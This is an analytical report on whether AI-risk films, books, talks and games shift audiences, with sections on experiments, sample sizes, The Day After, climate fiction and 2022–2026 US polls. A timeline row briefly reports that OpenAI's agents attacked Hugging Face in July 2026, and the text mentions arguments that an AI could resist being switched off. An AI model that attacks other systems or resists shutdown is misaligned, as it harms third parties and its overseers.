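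The story scored highest on both questions. Wilson scored the answers from −1 for less concerned to 3 for much more concerned, and the story averaged 1.88, compared with 1.24 to 1.52 for the other texts. On the regulation question it averaged 2.04, compared with 1.56 to 1.60. But only 25 people read each text, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Readers also spent more than four minutes on the story and less than two on the summary of expert opinion, so the story's length may have helped.

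*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports a larger test of stories that people write about their own lives under different government policies, with help from a group of AI programs also called the As-If Machine. Its two experiments were about science funding (1,007 people) and hackers' attacks on satellites (894 people), not AI risk. Some participants wrote a story with the machine, some read a short expert text on the same subject, and others wrote with the machine about something unrelated.

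| Effect of writing a story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading the expert's text | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close it felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading the expert's text | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

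The risk felt much closer in both experiments, but policy attitudes changed a lot in only one. The expert's text did worse. Subtracting one row from another shows that it made the risk feel closer than unrelated writing did, by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. On policy attitudes, it beat the unrelated writing by only about 0.13 for satellites and did slightly worse than it for science funding. A film about AI could likewise make viewers feel that the danger is near without making them want any particular law.

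Researchers could easily repeat the experiment with AI risk as the subject. The AI made risks feel closer even to people who disliked AI. Some of them might object to an AI helping them write about human extinction, but researchers could test that.

### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and others, and the audience had the last 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

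The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies go ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The median answer rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% afterwards, which they report as 50% and 70%.

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the event sound more persuasive than it was, because the median can only move from one answer range to the next, and a few people were enough to move it. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and six gave a lower one. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

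These 89 people were quite different from the general public. Organisers had advertised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to the Harvard Book Store's mailing list. About half worked outside academia, 13 were retired and only four were undergraduates. Almost half said they had already heard a great deal about the arguments or knew them at expert level. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although they weren't asked to assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded.

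Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about them, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 10 points among the 31 people with moderate knowledge and by three among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs.

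If the arguments themselves were persuasive, we would expect this pattern, since the experts had already heard them. But newcomers may also be quicker to defer to a confident speaker. The measure is also flawed because Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who had just learned something alarming might well decide that they had known little before.

Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if people were more inclined to go up than down than if both were equally likely. This addresses chance but doesn't separate persuasion from a demand effect, which would also make people go up. It helps that the surveys were anonymous, but the audience had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped they would become more worried and who co-wrote the results. The 40 people who answered only the first survey could also have affected the result,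 if those who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early. Nobody reports surveying any of the audience again a month later.

Still, the event probably changed some minds. It was an hour of argument with no plot or characters, so it is better evidence about talks than about films. Soares also had an advantage, because his audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title.

### Speakers whom the audience agrees with

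A warning may persuade viewers only if they feel that the person on screen is like them. Igartua, González-Vázquez and Arcila-Calderón (2022), in *Using testimonial narratives to persuade people about artificial intelligence*, tested one kind of likeness, shared attitudes, in an online experiment with 652 people. Participants watched a short video in which someone talked about using an AI system instead of the telephone to book medical appointments. The speaker was positive about AI in one version and ambivalent in the other.

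The positive speaker increased identification only among people who already had positive beliefs about AI, and the ambivalent speaker only among people who already had negative ones. Identification and thinking about the message in turn statistically accounted for differences in viewers' attitudes and willingness to use AI. As with the robot film, the evidence for these later links is weaker than for the first one.

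The researchers ran this experiment before ChatGPT existed, and they used a story about booking an appointment to try to make people more favourable to AI. The result may not hold for warnings about extinction. If it does, a film whose hero is frightened of AI from the first scene will mostly appeal to people who are already frightened. A hero who begins as an enthusiast might do better with enthusiasts. Daniel Roher, who is torn between hope and fear throughout *The AI Doc*, could appeal to both groups or to neither.

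### How many people a test needs

Many of these studies were too small to detect the effects they were looking for. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four experiments out of five would detect it. They also usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is then:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect)² ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect)²

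The effect is measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. To detect an effect of 0.1, a researcher needs 15.7 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people in each group and 3,140 altogether. An effect of that size would move an average person to about the 54th percentile. No individual viewer would notice the change, but it could matter if millions of people saw the film.

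Doubling the size of an effect cuts the number of people needed to detect it to a quarter. Detecting an effect of 0.24, about the average for stories in the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled, would take 280 people per group. An older meta-analysis that Igartua and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.19 between exposure to stories and attitudes. That is equivalent to an effect of about 0.39, which would take about 105 people per group to detect.

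Wilson had 25 readers per text, enough to reliably detect only differences between two texts of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and few stories are that much better than an essay. The As-If Machine experiment on science funding had about 336 people per group, if its three groups were equal in size. If the machine's true effect on attitudes was the 0.10 that the researchers measured, an experiment of that size would fail to detect it about three times in four, so the nonsignificant result doesn't show that the machine had no effect.

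Asking people the same question beforehand reduces the number of participants needed, provided there is still a comparison group. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answer removes about half of the variation between people, so the study needs 800 people per group instead of 1,570. However, participants can tell from the first question what the study is about.

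Cost probably explains why nobody tests long films this way. Wilson paid $125.71 for about three minutes of each of 80 people's time, or roughly 52 cents per person per minute. At that rate, showing a 100-minute film to 3,140 people would cost more than $160,000, about what 80,000 Hours spent on its *AI 2027* video. A test that only had to detect an effect of 0.24 would cost about $29,000, which is a lot for a student but very little for a studio or a large foundation.

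### Works that nobody seems to have tested

By early October 2026, more than six months after *The AI Doc* reached cinemas, nobody appears to have published a study of its audience. Published material includes reviews, campaign pages and accounts of events such as Dartmouth's screening, where a panel of academics gave their own opinions. A survey of the audience at that screening would have been hard to interpret, because the host asked people to watch critically and the panel criticised the film as soon as it ended.

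The Center for Humane Technology wants the film to create "massive public pressure", and asks viewers to share it with five people and host a screening. Those screenings could be used to test the film cheaply, because the viewers would come without being paid. The host could randomly choose half the audience to fill in a questionnaire before the film, and give the other half the same one afterwards. The two halves would differ only by chance and by having seen the film, and nobody would answer twice. Sixteen screenings with 200 people each would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1, though people answering afterwards would still know what the film was meant to make them think.

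There are no published results to rely on for *Slaughterbots* or *Writing Doom* either, so it's safest to treat both as untested. The same is true of the novels, where the only evidence is testimony from readers who liked them.

Among games, *Intelligence Rising* has come closest to being tested. It is a strategy game in which participants explore how the development of advanced AI might go. It began in 2019 as unstructured role play, and its designers developed it further at a workshop in Oxford in February 2020. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes what the game's facilitators learned over four years, including recurring storylines and kinds of behaviour. They have watched many players race one another, but this doesn't show whether the game changed players' opinions, and the lessons are the facilitators' own.

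No test of a song or a meme about AI risk seems to have been published. A meme would be the easiest to test, since it takes a few seconds to look at. A researcher could show 1,570 people the shoggoth with the smiley face, show another 1,570 an unrelated cartoon, and ask both groups whether a polite chatbot can be trusted. At Wilson's rate, this would cost about $5,000.

A blank in the table means that no test with published results is known, though someone may have run one. The last two rows aren't art and are included for comparison.

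| Form | Best evidence found | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature film | *Robot and Frank* experiment, 56 students | A film without robots | Clearer idea of care robots; no significant change in willingness to use one; AI risk not measured |
| Documentary | | | |
| Short campaign film | | | |
| Novel | | | |
| Very short story | Ward's experiment, 1,794 people | The same risk described with statistics | Slightly more concern about AI risks |
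| Story written with an AI | *The As-If Machine*, 1,007 and 894 people | An expert's text; unrelated writing | Risks felt closer; mixed effects on policy attitudes; AI risk not tested |
| Video of a person telling their story | Igartua and colleagues, 652 people | A speaker with a different attitude to AI | More identification with a speaker who shared the viewer's attitude |
| Still image from fiction, with text | 2021 experiment by Brewer and others | Friendly images and texts | Least support for AI after a menacing image with a text about danger |
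| Song | | | |
| Game | | | |
| Meme | | | |
| News video or article | Oxford dissertation, 1,200 people | A control group | Higher ratings of existential risk; more support for regulation |
| Public talk | Kestin and Soares, 89 people | Nobody | Average estimate of the risk up from 50.5% to 56.9% |

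## What nuclear, climate and dystopian stories did to their audiences

There is little direct evidence about the effects of AI films, so people who argue about them often compare them with earlier films. The writer who proposed an AI blockbuster took *The Day After* as a model, and Tristan Harris hopes *The AI Doc* will do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for the climate. Sceptics can cite the same two films, because researchers found that both had smaller effects than their reputations suggest.

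### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its effects on ordinary people in and around Kansas City. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, the largest for any television film in history. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) gives a figure of more than 80 million. Even the lower figure is several hundred times the estimated audience for *The AI Doc* in its first two weeks in cinemas.

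The makers said the film took no side. They turned down government help because the Department of Defense insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. Campaigners for a nuclear weapons freeze still saw an opportunity, so they organised viewing parties and handed out discussion guides. Members of one doctors' group appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Conservatives predicted hysteria, and the publisher of *National Review* warned of an ignorant public panic. Both camps assumed that viewers would absorb the film's message and act on it.

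Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. They found that it did not transform people's views of armaments or nuclear war. The one surprising change was in favour of President Reagan, whose arms build-up the freeze campaigners opposed. Overpeck reports two similar poll results, which may overlap with this research. In one, support for the freeze did not change after the film. In the other, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies afterwards, and more thought nuclear war was unlikely.

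Surveying people a few hours apart leaves little time for other events to affect their answers, but it also leaves viewers no time to think the film over or talk about it. The researchers also couldn't separate the film's effect from that of the interview ABC showed straight after it, in which Secretary of State George Shultz said that the horror of nuclear war was the reason for American policy. Some of the support for Reagan may have come from that interview.

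Support for a nuclear freeze also had little room to rise. By 1982, polls had found that as many as eight in ten Americans favoured one. Up to eight in ten also doubted that the Soviet Union would honour a freeze, and *The Day After* did nothing to make the Soviets look more trustworthy.

A different survey had less discouraging results. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people at home two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking less about government policy and more about their feelings and intentions. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more. They thought they were less likely to survive one, had less wish to survive it, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film.

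It is odd that people planned to do more while believing it would achieve less. One explanation is that stating an intention takes no effort, and someone who has just watched a city burn may feel ashamed to say no. Schofield and Pavelchak measured what people intended, not what they later did.

Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the controversy around the film affected everyone, which is plausible after weeks of magazine covers and television debates. But other news that week also gave people reason to think about nuclear war. Two days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles, and the next day the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

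The expected panic did not happen. Doctors had cleared their schedules for the following day, but the telephone hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet. Overpeck describes a television news programme's interviews with two families on opposite sides of the nuclear freeze debate. The husband in the pro-deterrence family called the film propaganda and said it hadn't changed his opinion. The pro-freeze family thought it was a slap in the face for the complacent. Both families understood the film's message in the same way, but they still disagreed about whether it was right.

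### What Reagan wrote

Reagan asked for a screening of *The Day After* at Camp David a month before the broadcast, over his chief of staff's objections (Craig, 2023). In a diary entry that Mental Floss quotes, he called the film "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed". He couldn't say whether it would help the "anti-nukes", but he concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

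People who quote the diary as proof of the film's power tend to leave out that last part. The film upset Reagan, and he took it as support for his existing policy. He said much the same in public two days after the broadcast, calling the film well handled but adding that "it didn't say anything we didn't already know".

Craig makes a much larger claim for the film, linking it to what historians call "Reagan's Reversal", the president's turn towards a softer line on the Soviet Union. The timing roughly fits, as Reagan became more conciliatory from the autumn of 1983. But that autumn the Soviet air force also shot down a Korean airliner, and in early November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. Mikhail Gorbachev, with whom Reagan eventually reached agreements, came to power in 1985. A historian interviewed in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years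 on* thinks people tend to overrate the film's influence because Reagan had been an actor, and sees the film more as a reflection of the mood of the time.

Overpeck finds no immediate effect on foreign policy. The film did persuade Reagan that nobody could win a nuclear war. When he realised that some people in both countries' armed forces thought otherwise, he sped up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned missile shield he had announced eight months before the broadcast. He also went ahead with the new missiles in Europe. If the film influenced him, the immediate result was more research on a weapons system, which was not what the freeze campaigners wanted.

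### Two climate films

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down a current in the North Atlantic, which sets off violent weather everywhere and then an ice age. Scientists argued about its accuracy before it opened. Critics expect films of this kind, like *The Terminator*, to make a real danger look silly.

Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, ran two national surveys for *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), one a week before the film opened and the other four weeks later. The second included extra people who had seen the film, because an ordinary sample might have had too few of them to compare with everyone else. He concluded that the film had considerably affected how viewers saw the risks of global warming.

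The comparison between viewers and others can't fully support that conclusion, because viewers chose to see the film. This is probably less of a problem than it would be for a documentary, since most people who see a film about a giant wave hitting New York go for the spectacle.

Leiserowitz also separated concern from worry. Both viewers and non-viewers said they were concerned about global warming, but fewer actively worried about it. He thinks this helps explain why Americans could call the problem serious and still rank it low among their priorities. Similarly, people in Seismic's 2025 survey ranked AI below war and unemployment, although more than half were concerned about particular effects of it.

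*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011), a study of *An Inconvenient Truth*, is unusual because it measured what people did. It used the sales records of Carbonfund, a non-profit that sells carbon offsets. A buyer typically pays about $100 for projects such as planting trees or generating renewable energy, to make up for a year of their own emissions. Jacobsen had the date and postal area of 12,902 purchases between March 2006 and March 2008, and a list of all 1,389 postal areas in which a cinema had shown the film.

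He compared areas within ten miles of a showing with areas farther away, because offsets were becoming more popular everywhere and a rise near the cinemas alone would not show that the film had an effect. To use invented numbers, suppose purchases rose by 80% near the cinemas, from 200 to 360, and by 20% farther away, from 20 to 24. The relative increase near the cinemas would be 50%, because 1.8 divided by 1.2 is 1.5.

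Jacobsen found that increase for June and July 2006, when the film took most of its money. At other times, the two kinds of area followed similar patterns. This makes it hard to argue that the increase arose only because people near the cinemas cared more about the environment, since that would have been true in April too. The result also can't be a demand effect, because the buyers didn't know they were in a study.

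But the 50% increase was from a small base. Jacobsen's figures imply that Carbonfund sold about 450 offsets a month in the nearby areas, averaged over the two years. A 50% increase for two months would be about 450 extra purchases, and probably fewer because sales were still growing in 2006. The film took about $20 million in those two months, which is roughly three million tickets at the prices of the time, or one extra purchase for every 7,000 tickets. Other retailers sold offsets too, and viewers may have done other things that Jacobsen couldn't measure, such as driving less. The Siliconversations video about AI got about one email to a politician for every 40 views, though sending an email, unlike buying an offset, is free.

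By the third month, the gap between the two kinds of area had returned to its usual size. The offsets covered a year, so anyone who still felt the same would have had reason to buy another in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found little evidence that people did.

He also can't tell whose behaviour changed. He quotes a *Time* article suggesting that people who were already convinced saw the film and worried more, while everyone else went to *Pirates of the Caribbean*. The extra buyers may well have been people who already cared about the climate and needed a push. That would still be useful to a campaign, but it falls short of converting the public, as Harris hopes to do.

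### Climate fiction in an experiment

Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a literary scholar, wanted to know whether critics' claims for climate fiction were justified. *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?* (Weber, 2024) reports that he and researchers at Yale ran an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans. The participants came from the groups that Yale's researchers call "concerned" and "cautious" about global warming, so the experiment left out committed deniers and the people who were most alarmed.

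The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three short stories. Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter" is set in a future American Southwest ruined by drought. In Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a sceptical businessman and a climate scientist talk on a plane while another passenger has a heart attack. The control group read a David Foster Wallace story unrelated to the environment.

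Both climate stories changed readers' views to a similar degree. Schneider-Mayerson reports in *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* that readers became more concerned that climate change would harm them and future generations, gave it a higher priority, and expected more droughts, poverty and refugees. He describes the effects as small to medium. Absorption in the story statistically accounted for many of these effects, and identification with the characters for some, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction*.

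When the researchers questioned the same people a month later, the differences from the control group had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant. An effect too small for the study to detect may have remained. Part of the original effect may also have been priming or a demand effect, both of which would be much weaker after a month.

Schneider-Mayerson is more hopeful. He thinks the effect of one short story is probably a lower limit on what climate fiction can do, because novels are longer and people meet the same message repeatedly in films, journalism and songs. He may be right about repetition, but participants read what the researcher gives them, and most of the people a writer wants to persuade never read the book outside an experiment.

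*The Influence of Climate Fiction* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018) surveyed 161 readers of climate novels. They tended to be younger, more liberal and more concerned about the climate than people who didn't read such books. Readers can usually tell the subject from the back cover before they choose a book. One teacher said that Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* had made her reconsider her values and priorities, after which her household started using recyclable shopping bags.

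Bacigalupi's thriller *The Water Knife*, which shows desperate migrants fighting over water in Arizona, did seem to attract more conservatives and moderates. Some readers sympathised with the migrants, but others reacted in ways Bacigalupi can't have wanted. Some came away grateful for their own comfort, and a reader who called himself very liberal wrote that he was frightened by what people without clean water might do to him to get his. Literary Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction* gives a similar example of a reader who, after a story about extinct birds, wanted to save money so that his children could buy water and air.

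These readers understood that the danger was serious, but they thought about protecting themselves rather than preventing it. Cameron Brick, a researcher quoted in the same article, thinks fear and grief can do harm if a story gives no sense of what anyone is doing about the problem, because people will want to stop thinking about it.

### Dystopias and political violence

Dystopian novels and films, such as *The Hunger Games*, usually have a cruel government and a hero who fights it. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on how such stories affect political attitudes. In all three, people exposed to the stories became more willing to say that radical political action, especially violent action, could be justified.

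Calvert Jones and Celia Paris found no evidence for the common complaint that dystopias make people trust politics less or feel powerless. This counts against Jill Lepore's claim that dystopia has become a fiction of submission, at least for the stories they tested. It also seems to conflict with Schofield and Pavelchak, who found that people felt less able to prevent a nuclear war after watching *The Day After*.

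The plots may explain the difference. In a typical dystopia for teenagers, a girl brings down a government. In *The Day After*, ordinary people suffer from a decision they had no part in. Audiences may plausibly learn from the first kind of story that resistance works and from the second that nothing they do matters. But nobody has tested the two kinds against each other, and the studies were published 29 years apart and used quite different methods.

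The finding about violence is a concern for people who want to warn about AI, because a film-maker who follows the advice to give viewers a hero and something to fight might reduce their despair but also make attacks on laboratories or their staff seem more acceptable. Jones and Paris measured only attitudes, and saying that violence can be justified is very far from committing it, but an audience of millions will include a few people who are already close to acting.

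### The average story, and how long it lasts

Any single film may be unusual, so an average across experiments is more informative. The best estimate comes from Rahmani and colleagues, who pooled experiments on stories and found an average effect on attitudes of 0.276 standard deviations. If 50 of every 100 people who hadn't seen a film agreed with its message, an effect of that size would mean about 61 of every 100 viewers agreed. Effects tended to be smaller in field studies, so a film on general release would probably persuade fewer people.

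The estimate draws on experiments in 12 countries, and the researchers found little evidence that scholars had left disappointing results unpublished. But they excluded anything in print, so their average doesn't apply to novels or short stories. The effect was also largest for prejudice against groups such as migrants and people with HIV. A story can reduce prejudice by getting viewers to like one person from the group, and AI risk has no obvious equivalent.

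Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, found correlations of 0.17 for both beliefs and intentions, which would mean an increase from 50 people in 100 to about 63. By contrast, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which pooled 25 studies with 9,330 people, found a correlation of 0.063, or an increase to about 55 people in 100. Audio and video stories had a significant effect in those studies, but printed stories did not. The figure may be low partly because the researchers compared stories with other health messages, which is a harder test than comparing them with nothing.

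How long such effects last is less certain. Oschatz and Marker describe three possibilities: the effects of stories could fade as fast as those of other messages, faster because an absorbed audience never examines the argument, or more slowly because people keep thinking about the plot. A 2007 study even reported that the effects of fiction grow over time. Oschatz and Marker's own results best fit the view that the effects of stories and other messages fade at the same rate. For beliefs, though, stories were no more effective than other messages at any point, so a good lecture might work equally well for convincing people that an AI could resist being switched off.

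Rahmani and colleagues report that some effects lasted months or even years, which seems to conflict with the climate stories, whose effects faded within one month. Repeated exposure may explain the difference. Their studies included television series and radio dramas as well as single films, and people who follow a drama for weeks have many chances to absorb its message. The climate experiment gave people only one short story.

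### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI risk has much in common with nuclear and climate risk. Most of the harm lies in the future, one person can do little about it, and a remedy would probably require agreement between rival governments. As with fossil fuels, powerful companies profit from AI and ordinary people find it useful. These similarities make the older studies worth reading, but some of their findings depended on what audiences knew at the time.

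When *The Day After* aired in 1983, Americans had known about nuclear weapons for 38 years. They had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and most already favoured a freeze, so the film had few new facts to give them. Fewer people have heard the arguments about misaligned AI. In Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard, the people who knew least about those arguments changed their estimates most. The lack of movement on nuclear policy is therefore a poor guide to what a clear film about AI could do, unless critics are right that everybody already fears AI.

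Film-makers also have a harder job with AI. Everyone in the nuclear debate, including Reagan, agreed that a nuclear war would be horrible, but they disagreed about how to prevent one. Many people doubt that an AI could take control at all, and showing them a ruined city doesn't explain how that could happen. *The Day After* could leave out the causes of its war and still be believable, but an AI film that did the same would be no more convincing than other robot films.

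People frightened by the same danger can want different policies, and this should also be true of AI. After *The Day After*, viewers could want either fewer missiles or a stronger deterrent, and the president wanted a stronger deterrent. A viewer frightened by a film about superintelligence could want a treaty against building it, or could want their own country to build it before China does. Developers already use the argument about China to explain why they can't slow down. A film that ends with the catastrophe gives viewers no reason to prefer the treaty, so a campaigner who wants one would have to make the case for it in the plot.

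A film today is much less likely to affect people who never saw it, as *The Day After* did. In 1983 most American viewers had only a handful of channels, and more than half of all adults watched the film on the evening it aired. A Netflix documentary competes with thousands of other titles, and people watch it on different days. It could still cause a controversy that reaches non-viewers, but *The AI Doc* had not caused one on that scale by October 2026, six months after its release.

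The effects of films about AI will probably fade quickly too, since one study found this pattern in carbon offset purchases and another found it in stated opinions. If so, campaigners should ask viewers to act within days of seeing a film. Climate campaigners had an advantage because a worried viewer in 2006 could buy carbon offsets, which were at least meant to reduce the problem. The nearest equivalent for AI is writing to a legislator, which helps only if the legislator acts.

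## Have such works moved national opinion or government policy?

Americans worry about AI more than they did five years ago, and films and books about AI risk came out during those years. Before crediting the works, we would want evidence that people worry about the dangers the works describe, that this worry grew when people could have seen or read them, and that no other explanation fits equally well. Influence on government is a separate question, because a work may change policy by persuading a single person, such as the president.

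### Concern about AI in general

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results so far, in percentages:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
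| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The latest survey, on 22–28 June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. When two surveys are each that precise, their results have to differ by about 2.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rise from 50% to 52% in the last year therefore means little, but the rise from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and August 2023 is far too large to be chance. (Pew used different wording in 2021, which doesn't affect that comparison.)

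The overall share of U.S. adults concerned about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but the share in some age groups has. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

Pew's question doesn't mention catastrophe, so someone frustrated by customer service chatbots and someone who expects human extinction could both answer that they are more concerned than excited.

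### Extinction, jobs and politics

When pollsters ask about extinction, between about a quarter and three quarters of people seem worried, depending on the wording. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported an early survey from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes another, for the magazine *The Argument*. Public First ran a third for Politico, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The last two in the table are from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and from ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

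| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 18–21 July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | about 75% |
| *The Argument* | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
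| ABC, Post and Ipsos | Published October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

Politico's 63% combines the 17% of 2,064 adults polled who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The summary is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily think that 63% expect this to happen. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 2.2 points, and an online poll may be less accurate.

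The polls in the table asked different questions, so differences between rows can't be read as a trend. The apparent fall from 75% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 could come entirely from the difference in questions. The 2023 poll does show that almost three years before *The AI Doc* came out, most voters would already agree, if asked, that AI might threaten humanity.

The October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos is the most useful for separating extinction from other worries, because the same people rated all of them. While 33% saw a high risk of extinction, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems. Pessimism about work has also grown in Pew's surveys, where the share expecting AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

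Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which made headlines in October 2026, is mostly about dangers other than AI. AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Of those surveyed, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of the first and 49.7% of the second. With a margin of error of 3.79 points, the survey cannot reliably order the fears ranked third to tenth, as Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* points out.

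Chapman had not asked about these two fears before, so its survey cannot show the sudden rise that headline suggests. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* shows that 49.2% of people in 2025 were already afraid of the one other AI risk it had asked about, AI replacing people in the workforce. The 2026 survey questioned 1,221 adults from 7 to 21 April, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, before that summer's hacking incidents.

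Even people who expect extinction may not treat it as a political issue. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but nearly all of them (25% of the full sample) left it out of their top two issues. Some may not believe what they told the pollster, while others may believe it but see nothing for a politician to do.

### Films, books and their rivals

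The only large jump in Pew's surveys came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT had been released less than two weeks before the first of those surveys, so most Americans got to know it between the two. Newspapers reported warnings from prominent AI researchers that spring, and in May the heads of the main AI companies signed the statement on extinction. Two popular films about dangerous AI also opened in those months, *M3GAN* in January and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* in July. Since all of these events fit the timing, the timing alone can't show whether the films contributed to the jump.

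The more recent works are easier to check against the polls, because the dates are further apart.

| 2026 | Work or event | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | *The AI Doc* opens in cinemas | |
| 7–21 April | | Chapman |
| 22–28 June | | Pew |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower AI development | |
| 13–15 September | | Politico |
| 15 September | *The AI Doc* reaches Netflix in the United States | |
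| 5 October | *Artificial* premieres | |

*Artificial* came too late to affect any of these polls, and *The AI Doc* reached Netflix on the last day of Politico's poll. Pew ran surveys in June 2025 and June 2026, before and after both the cinema release of *The AI Doc* and the publication of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Concern rose by two points between the surveys, which could be chance. Pew asks about AI in daily life, so the works might have raised fear of extinction without changing people's answers.

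YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the one comparison over time on extinction itself. The share of liberals who worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. Party politics is a simpler explanation than the influence of a film, because President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and his supporters and opponents may have adjusted their views accordingly. But a film could also produce this pattern if mostly liberals saw it or believed it.

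Fear for jobs is a strong rival explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and their general concern about AI rose from 39% to 55%. Many of them are looking for their first proper job. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*). But jobs can't explain everything, because people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses, from 69% to 72%, while their general concern fell by nine points.

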